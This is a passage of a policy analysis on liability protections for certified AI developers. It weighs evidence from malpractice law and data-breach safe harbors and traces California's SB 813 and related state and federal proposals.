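Kachalia and colleagues saw more promise in safer care. Where doctors had strayed from a guideline, reviewers judged that following it would have prevented the injury in 63.1 percent of cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. In a survey that AHRQ describes, 82 percent of responding health care providers said a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more closely. But people do not always do what they say in surveys, and there was no safe harbor law against which to test their answers when *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* appeared in 2019. Old claims also leave out most victims. The Oregon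 task force cites studies from other states in which at least 97.5 percent of patients injured by negligence never filed a claim.

For AI, the 1 percent figure is probably too low. A medical guideline covers one kind of treatment, whereas Ball's certificate would cover nearly every misuse claim against a company, and a single case whose outcome it changed could be worth $600 million. The Oregon research is more useful as a warning about standards. Doctors, lawyers and insurers told the researchers to choose guidelines that were "simple, clear, and noncontroversial," and few AI safety standards meet any of these criteria.

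### Military patients who could not sue

American military hospitals provide a real-world test of full immunity. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies the period from 2003 to 2013, when active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base could not sue over negligent care. Retirees and the families of active-duty patients could sue, as could any patient treated at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

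Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients treated on base, who could not sue their doctors, with those treated off base, who could. To separate the effect of immunity from other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they subtracted the gap between on-base and off-base care among patients who could sue in both places. They also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could. The records covered nearly 12 million people, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), but the analysis included only hospital inpatients.

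Under both methods, immunity appeared to reduce the amount of care by about 5 percent. Patients who could not sue had 22 percent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in deaths, readmissions and similar outcomes, though they did not consider this conclusive. NBER cautions that military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, which may change how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and that active-duty patients are healthier than the general population.

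This is the best evidence for Ball's doubts about negligence suits, since removing liability saved money and did no visible damage. But the same base hospitals treated families and retirees who could sue, so they still had a legal reason to train staff and check equipment, which also benefited the patients who couldn't sue. The study measures the effect of barring only some patients from suing, whereas a full safe harbor would bar all victims of misuse.

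Doctors and AI developers also differ in whether they pay for their own precautions. A doctor who orders a needless scan for fear of a lawsuit rarely pays for it, so liability can easily push doctors into doing too much. A developer pays for its own testing and loses sales while it waits for the results. It therefore has more reason than a doctor to cut precautions once the threat of lawsuits disappears, and it might cut some that were worth having.

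### Changing the standard of care

A cap on damages reduces what a careless doctor pays without changing what counts as careless. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) compared caps with reforms that changed the standard of care. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to measure deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented, and injuries and complications in childbirth.

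Caps on compensation for pain and suffering made little difference. In the simplest version of the analysis, the five hospital measures ranged from 2.2 percent better to 0.8 percent worse after a state adopted a cap, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The data could not rule out a decline of 4 to 7 percent, depending on the measure. Frakes and Jena cite two other studies with worse results. One found that caps increased preventable complications in childbirth, and the other found more medical injuries after Texas adopted a cap in 2003.

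Changing the standard had a much larger effect. During the period, 13 states and the District of Columbia stopped judging doctors by local custom and switched to a national standard. Where care had been worse than average, the switch required doctors to improve. Avoidable hospital stays there fell by 22 to 47 percent, depending on the statistical controls, and injuries to mothers fell by 13 to 29 percent. Where care had been better than average, the new rule arguably allowed doctors to do less, but quality mostly did not fall. The largest decline in quality was an 11 percent rise in preventable childbirth complications.

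Two related studies also suggest that doctors respond to legal standards. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimated that adopting a national standard closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between state and national rates of use for various treatments and tests. Frakes (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that local surgery rates also moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties.

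Replacing a safe harbor with a presumption changes how often a careless developer pays, so in this respect it resembles adding or removing a cap. Raising the requirements for a certificate is more like adopting a national standard. If developers respond as doctors did, legislators should worry more about what certifying bodies require than about how much weight courts give the certificate.

There are good reasons to doubt that the findings on malpractice damages caps would apply to safe harbors for AI developers. The caps limited one kind of damages, while a full safe harbor removes liability for negligence entirely. Frakes and Jena think caps had little effect because malpractice law mostly held doctors to their own customs, so it required little beyond what they already did. AI developers cannot rely on custom in the same way, so the threat of damages may influence them more. Medicine may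 also be moving away from custom. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes how the American Law Institute revised its standard in 2024 to rely less on custom and more on reasonable care.

Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors may have improved more because they learned from the new standard what better care looked like than because they feared lawsuits. Similar guidance could help a small AI company that has never run a serious safety test. It would help a frontier developer less, since the developer usually knows more about its models than the body that certifies them.

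National standards can also delay improvements. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026) summarizes a study by Mushinski and Zahran of births between 1990 and 2002, when obstetricians' professional guidance on vaginal birth after a cesarean changed. Doctors under a national standard were slower to adopt a practice before it became part of that standard, and quicker afterward. A certified developer could usually add a safeguard without breaking any rules, but it could risk its certificate by replacing a required method with a better one, such as using software that proved more reliable than the human reviewers the certificate specified. The more protection the certificate gave, the less willing the developer would be to switch before the standard changed.

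### Drugs and vaccines

Most of the liability protections drug makers have had would be poor tests of how liability affects safety. From 1996 until 2024, Michigan largely barred product liability suits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, unless the company had misled the agency or bribed its officials. Companies that complied were close to immune. But a drug maker sells the same pill in every state, so it still had to consider suits elsewhere. A developer that releases one model nationwide would be in the same position if only one state adopted a safe harbor. People harmed by the model in that state would lose their claims at once, but the developer's precautions might hardly change.

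Under Supreme Court decisions from 2009 and 2011, patients can sue the makers of brand-name drugs over inadequate warnings but generally cannot sue the makers of generic copies, because federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the original. Generic makers therefore have a form of immunity. Comparing the two groups' safety records would still reveal little about how immunity affects incentives, because a generic company cannot change the warning by itself and copies an older drug whose risks doctors already know.

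In 1986, Congress gave vaccine makers partial immunity and set up a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. People injured by a covered vaccine must apply to the fund, which does not require them to prove negligence, before they can sue the manufacturer. Ball's proposal has no such fund. Vaccine makers also need a federal license for every product, so even a good safety record under the 1986 law would be weak evidence of what happens when companies can choose whether to be checked.

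### Ohio's defense for data breaches

Ohio has the closest existing equivalent to Ball's bargain. Its 2018 Data Protection Act offers businesses a legal incentive to adopt written cybersecurity programs, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. If hackers steal personal data from a business whose program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, the business has an affirmative defense to tort claims that its security was inadequate. The program must suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools.

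The business must prove that it met all these conditions, and customers can still sue for breach of contract or under other statutes. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* warns that compliance may be hard to prove because many of the frameworks describe their requirements only in general terms. Ohio has no body that certifies compliance, so a company may not learn whether it qualifies until someone sues it.

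Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states that had laws of this general kind by April 2026. None of the laws creates a presumption.

| State | In force since | Protection | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2010 | No damages for a breach | Payment-card standard or encryption; no gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| Ohio | 2018 | Affirmative defense to tort claims | Written program that follows a recognized framework |
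| Utah | 2021 | Affirmative defense to state-law claims | Written program that follows a recognized framework |
| Connecticut | 2021 | No punitive damages | Recognized framework; no gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Iowa | 2023 | Affirmative defense to tort claims | Written program that follows a recognized framework |
| Tennessee | 2024 | No class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
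| Texas | 2025 | No exemplary damages | Fewer than 250 employees; recognized framework |
| Nebraska | 2025 | No class actions | No gross or willful negligence |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Affirmative defense under the state's breach law | Reasonable safeguards and notice of breaches |

To qualify for the defense, Iowa also requires a company's security budget to be at least as large as its "maximum probable loss," according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. An AI statute could use a similar test to require greater precautions when the danger is greater. If the statute multiplied each possible loss by its probability, a developer with a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing $50 billion in damage would have to spend at least $50 million a year. However, the developer would have a strong incentive to underestimate its risk.

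Nobody seems to have measured whether Ohio's law persuaded more businesses to adopt the frameworks or reduced the number of breaches. Its spread to other states shows that legislators like the idea, but not all officials do. A working group of state attorneys general, CWAG (2021), called for public discussion of such laws but conceded that "unanimity on this issue is not possible."

A good study would be hard to design. Insurers and large customers often require the same frameworks, so a business might adopt one for reasons unrelated to the law. An Ohio company with customers across the country may also face suits under the laws of other states. Breach counts are unreliable because a company that improves its monitoring may discover intrusions it would have missed before. Certified AI developers could similarly report more misuse than careless ones only because they looked for it.

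### Too few disasters to count

Frakes and Gruber could look for harm because hospitals treat millions of people and some patients die every day. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and the disasters that most worry legislators are rare. If five developers each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a $50 billion incident, the chance that none of them would cause one within ten years would be about 95 percent. If a safe harbor doubled each developer's risk, that chance would still be about 90 percent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had not made developers less careful.

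Researchers could instead measure precautions, such as how long suspicious accounts wait for review or how quickly a developer fixes a safeguard after a warning. But developers choose whether to seek certification, and if the most careful ones did, certification would look effective even if it changed nothing. In the military study, by contrast, patients' right to sue depended on their status and where they received care, not on how careful their doctors were. With so few AI developers, a new head of safety at one company could also distort the results.

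Small frauds happen often enough that a few years of data might show whether Ball's safe harbor made developers careless about harms below the threshold. But decades could pass without a case above the threshold, where the presumption would apply.

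## What legislatures have done with the idea

The first version of California's SB 813 offered developers a safe harbor, and the second offered a presumption of reasonable care. The version that became law in September 2026 has neither, and no version is known to have had a harm threshold. Ball's combination of a presumption and a harm threshold seems never to have come before a legislature. Ohio's HB 628 contains only the presumption, and Illinois SB 3444 had only the threshold.

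### From a safe harbor to a presumption

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. By March 26, Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced the text with a plan for private certification of AI, as the versions collected by CalMatters show. The new text declared that "reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation." An AI safety nonprofit called Fathom proposed the bill and campaigned for it. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Ball helped come up with the idea and was a policy fellow at Fathom by October 2025.

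The bill gave defendants far more protection than Ball's paper proposed a few weeks later. Its affirmative defense covered malfunctions as well as user misuse, and only intentional misconduct defeated it. Both the developer of a certified model and the businesses that deployed it could use the defense.

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity makes people less careful and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. A business using a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, since it could hardly have intended a harm it knew nothing about. If a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the family might be unable to sue under a right that another California bill was about to create. Staff also suggested that developers might not need legal protection as a reward, because certification could earn them the trust of customers and government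 buyers.

The supervision looked weak too. The attorney general had to license at least one certifying body and could not change the plans that applicants submitted. Each body would audit its own independence. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to do the work.

Consumer attorneys argued that people should not lose their claims because a certifying body had set poor standards. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would escape liability if the drone was certified, even if the attorney general was already trying to revoke the certifier's license. The example is a stronger objection to SB 813 than to Ball's safe harbor, which would not cover a malfunction without misuse.

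Industry groups also opposed the bill, even though it offered their members near-total immunity from negligence claims. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifying bodies and complained that the bill didn't define terms such as "heightened care." TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to use established standards organizations instead. Both thought the scheme gave industry too small a role. Their opposition is some evidence that legal protection alone is not enough to gain companies' support, though these groups represent many businesses that would never train a frontier model.

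A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 because they thought AI was changing too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. They argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster while still answering to the government.

The committee kept the certification scheme but replaced the defense with the weak presumption of care, which protected only developers. It also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifying bodies. The committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025.

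### How the presumption disappeared

The amended bill went next to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which put it on a list of bills with significant costs and then held it back on May 23, according to Plural Policy (2025). Committee staff had warned about the cost of trials and of the attorney general's new duties.

Fathom at first continued to support legal protection for companies. In October 2025 its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined bill would change the type of protection they received. He still described certification as a way for companies to reduce their legal risk in exchange for meeting a higher standard of care. Fathom hoped several states would adopt similar laws and produce something close to a national system without action by Congress.

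On January 5, 2026, McNerney deleted the presumption and put no other protection in its place. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, lists the changes as the author's own amendments. The Senate's published analysis does not give a reason. The Judiciary Committee's dislike of immunity and the projected court costs are plausible explanations. Time was also short, because bills left over from 2025 had to pass their first chamber by the end of January. The Senate approved this one 31–7 on January 27.

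After McNerney deleted the presumption, TechNet's complaint was now that the bill "lacks clear incentives," and the Senate still listed the consumer attorneys as opponents. On August 30, eight months after the deletion, the Senate's analysis still included the old cost estimate, with its warning that the presumption might make trials more complex.

In June 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney paired SB 813 with a plan for a state registry of AI auditors, which his office announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. The bill would now create a commission to write two sets of voluntary standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for advanced safety. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a sentence about how courts should treat an audit. The committee said only that the change responded to feedback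 from interested groups.

Legislators also dropped the commission, which Assembly staff expected to cost tens of millions of dollars, and in late August gave a smaller set of duties to the existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed this version 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed to it 37–0 the same day. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | Who could use it |
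|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct | Any defendant |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developers |
| January 2026 | Not specified, so ordinary law applied | Not specified |
| July 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Not limited to either side |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Not limited to either side |

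In the early versions of the bill, the size of the harm could affect a certifying body's license but not a developer's protection from a victim's lawsuit, which was the same for a $10,000 loss as for a $10 billion one. Under the bill as it stood in 2025, a certifying body could lose its license if a model it had certified caused "significant harm." The January 2026 version changed this to "material harm" of a kind the body was supposed to check for. The bill defined neither phrase, though the Chamber of Commerce had asked what "significant harm" meant.

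By the end, the Senate's list of supporters included Anthropic, Fathom and the AI safety group Encode. Anthropic argued that independent experts should "check the homework" of AI developers. By then, Fathom was relying on arguments that did not depend on a liability shield. It said that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors, and that other states might recognize California's verifiers much as they recognize professional licenses. The Judiciary Committee suggested that trust may be enough of a reward, and the law will test that.

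### What the new law does in court

The law has one sentence on lawsuits over harm from AI. If somebody has audited the system under a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A jury can therefore hear about the audit and decide how much it proves, roughly as it could have in a negligence case without the new law.

The sentence could matter more in design-defect claims. California limits the evidence of industry custom that manufacturers can offer in those cases, so a developer might otherwise have trouble getting an audit admitted. The new law applies to any action alleging that the development, modification or use of AI caused harm, and the developer could argue that this includes design-defect claims. A judge could presumably still exclude an audit that was likely to mislead the jury.

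An audit can also help the plaintiff, because the law makes it relevant whether or not the developer passed. If auditors had told the developer in the hospital case that nobody was reading its security alerts, the hospitals would want the jury to see the audit report. They could also point out who paid for it, since the law lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

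The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent on the Senate's final list, objected that the law gives "identified standards" weight in court without defining them. The criticism is fair, because when legislators removed the commission, they also removed its duty to publish standards. The agency must still consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as a verifier, and working groups will help it identify others. A developer could argue that its auditor used one of these standards, and a plaintiff could reply that the agency had only considered the standard, without approving it for judging AI models.

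The Alliance also feared that courts would come to expect voluntary audits. The law does not require audits or make a company liable solely for failing to meet a standard. But plaintiffs can argue that a reasonable developer would have hired an independent auditor. If juries accept this, the law could raise the standard of care, the opposite of what the shield in the first version would have done.

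Records may be harder to find than under earlier versions of the law, which required certifying bodies to keep documents related to their work for ten years. The final law requires verifiers to keep for five years the unredacted originals of documents they submit to the state, but it has no general rule about audit files.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop requirements for verifiers, so cases that test the law's sentence on audits may be years away.

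### Virginia and Connecticut

Legislators in Virginia and Connecticut also took up independent verification in 2026. TechNet told the Assembly committee that Connecticut's SB 5 contained a pilot program and that Ohio's HB 628 was a similar but distinct framework. It warned that companies could face technically incompatible sets of best practices. A pilot program can show whether verifiers are competent without settling how much weight courts should give their findings, whereas HB 628 would give a certificate great weight from the start.

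### When the victim or the court is in another state

A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, but a state can give the developer a presumption only in cases that the state's law governs. Suppose Ohio passes HB 628 and criminals use a California company's certified model to attack hospitals in Ohio and Michigan. The Michigan hospitals sue in Michigan, which has no such presumption.

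The Michigan court has to choose which state's law to apply. Courts use several methods, but in injury cases they usually apply the law of the state where the injury happened, here Michigan, unless another state has a stronger connection to the dispute. Under Michigan law, the company's Ohio certificate would be evidence of care, but the hospitals would not have to rebut Ohio's presumption. An Ohio hospital would have to prove one of the grounds listed in HB 628 as well as the lapse, so two juries could find the same lapse and reach different results.

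Ohio cannot force Michigan to change this. The Constitution requires states to respect one another's laws, but a state with a real connection to an injury can generally apply its own. In 1955 the Supreme Court let Arkansas apply its tort law to a workplace injury there, even though the Missouri statute covering the worker barred the suit. A developer can specify in its contracts which state's law applies, but that doesn't bind a hospital that never signed one.

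The Ohio hospitals might try to avoid HB 628 by suing in California, where the developer is based. California courts ask which state's policy would suffer more if its law did not apply. In 2010 the California Supreme Court decided the case of a man who had been exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma and became ill after moving to California. It applied an Oklahoma time limit that protected the manufacturer, partly because Oklahoma had an interest in deciding the liability of companies that did business there. The developer would argue that Ohio has the same interest in companies that sell AI to its residents.

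Winning that argument might not be enough to get the presumption. Courts normally follow their own trial procedures even when they apply another state's tort law. The Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of these rules, treats burdens of proof and presumptions as procedure unless their main purpose is to affect who wins. A California judge would probably find that HB 628's presumption has that purpose, since proof of ordinary carelessness can't rebut it. The weak presumption in the 2025 version of SB 813 mostly affected how a trial would run, so a court in another state could have ignored it. A safe harbor is easier to enforce in another state's courts because it plainly decides whether the victim has a claim.

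A hospital and a developer from different states can often have their case heard in federal court, but this rarely changes the result. Under a 1941 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge chooses between states' laws as the courts of the state where the judge sits would. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 302, a federal court in California should then give Ohio's presumption whatever effect a California state court would.

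Rule 302 is less clear for smaller factual disputes. The committee that drafted the federal rules thought state law should control presumptions about an essential part of a claim or defense, but not what it called "tactical" ones. Reasonable care is an essential part of a negligence claim, so Rule 302 would cover a presumption about it. A state presumption that the certifying body received an email might instead follow the weaker federal rule.

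Rule 302 does not require federal courts to follow every state procedure. In January 2026 the Supreme Court held that federal courts need not follow a Delaware law requiring malpractice plaintiffs to file an expert's affidavit with their complaint. The same could happen to a state law requiring people injured by AI to produce evidence of carelessness before discovery. Federal judges would still apply the state's presumption, but they might let plaintiffs see the developer's files before producing that evidence.

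### What Congress could do

Congress can set one national rule for developers. The simplest way would be to keep state-law claims and add a federal presumption to them. Congress did something similar for small planes in 1994, when it barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. State courts must apply that limit even when state law governs the rest of the case. The RISE Act would likewise give developers federal immunity from certain claims over professional use of AI.

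A federal AI statute would have to specify the burden needed to rebut the presumption. If Congress wrote only that certified developers are presumed careful, lawyers could argue that the words meant different things in Michigan and California, because states treat presumptions differently. Congress could prevent this dispute by requiring, for example, that plaintiffs in every court prove carelessness by clear and convincing evidence.

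Congress could instead create a federal claim and make it the only way to recover damages. The federal rules would then govern the presumption in federal court, unless Congress wrote a different rule. But the law could still vary by state, since Congress can let courts borrow most of the rules from the states, as it did for claims over certified terrorist attacks.

Congress could also set a minimum federal duty and let states require more. Developers would know that minimum, but state juries could still find that reasonable care required something else. State presumptions could continue to apply to state claims.

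Developers would get the strongest protection if Congress preempted, or overrode, state negligence claims without creating a federal one. An injured hospital would then have no negligence claim and, in effect, the developer would be immune. Judges hesitate to infer that Congress intended this. In a 1984 case about plutonium contamination, the Supreme Court found it hard to believe that Congress would remove all means of suing without saying so.

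| Federal approach | Claim the victim could bring | What happens to a state presumption |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | State claim | Applies where that state's law governs |
| Federal presumption added to state claims | State claim | Gives way wherever the federal rule conflicts with it |
| Exclusive federal claim | Federal claim | Disappears unless Congress adopts state rules |
| Federal duty with state claims preserved | State claim, and possibly a federal one | Continues to apply to state claims |
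| Preemption with no new claim | None for the preempted harms | Has nothing left to apply to |

Small differences in the wording of a preemption clause can decide whether victims may sue. A federal statute on medical devices overrides state "requirements" that differ from federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that such requirements include duties under negligence law, so most patients cannot sue over devices that received the strictest form of federal approval. A federal boating statute overrides a state "law or regulation," and in 2002 the Court held that this wording did not stop a family from suing a manufacturer for failing to put a guard on a propeller.

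A drafter who carelessly used the boating language could remove certified AI developers' presumption and leave their liability in place, because a state statute creating a presumption is clearly a "law," but judge-made negligence rules might not be.

A harm threshold would work better in federal law than in state law, whatever form the presumption took. If an attack hit hospitals in 12 states, each state could have a different threshold, whereas Congress could require every court to accept a single finding on the total losses.

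### The federal proposals of 2026

The federal proposal closest to Ball's certification scheme is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. As the Assembly privacy committee describes it, a federal center would license independent verification organizations, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one. The organization would check twice a year whether the developer was following the law and had adequate safety practices. The center could refer violations to the attorney general.

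Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it needs liability protection to persuade companies to join. Congress wouldn't need that incentive if it could order companies to undergo audits. Illinois has already made audits compulsory in SB 315. In 2024, Anthropic thought it was too early to decide what a required testing system should look like. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to airplanes and calling for mandatory outside testing, with the government able to block a dangerous release.

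A presumption could still serve a purpose if audits were compulsory. Legislators might think that a company with a clean federal audit deserves some protection from juries that know less about AI than the auditors do. But they would have to defend that protection on its merits, since companies would no longer need an incentive to accept oversight. The arguments about poor standards and undiscovered dangers would be just as strong.

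A Senate draft from late 2026 combines a federal duty of care with preemption of state law. The duty would help victims in court only if they could sue over a breach or use it as evidence in a state case. If the government alone could enforce the duty and the preemption clause covered negligence claims, the hospitals would be worse off than they are today. If the clause covered only state safety regulations, they could still sue and might use a breach of the duty to show that the developer was careless.

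Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act is a separate liability proposal. Its effect on a presumption depends on whether it creates a new federal right to sue or relies on existing state claims. Congress could decide who has to prove care under a new federal right, while relying on state claims would leave each state free to favor developers or victims.

These proposals expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so the incoming Democratic majority will have to reintroduce any it wants to pursue. Legislators who want to make AI companies more liable would have little reason to start with a presumption in the companies' favor. They might accept one as a compromise with colleagues who want to preempt state lawsuits altogether, because an injured hospital could at least try to rebut the presumption.
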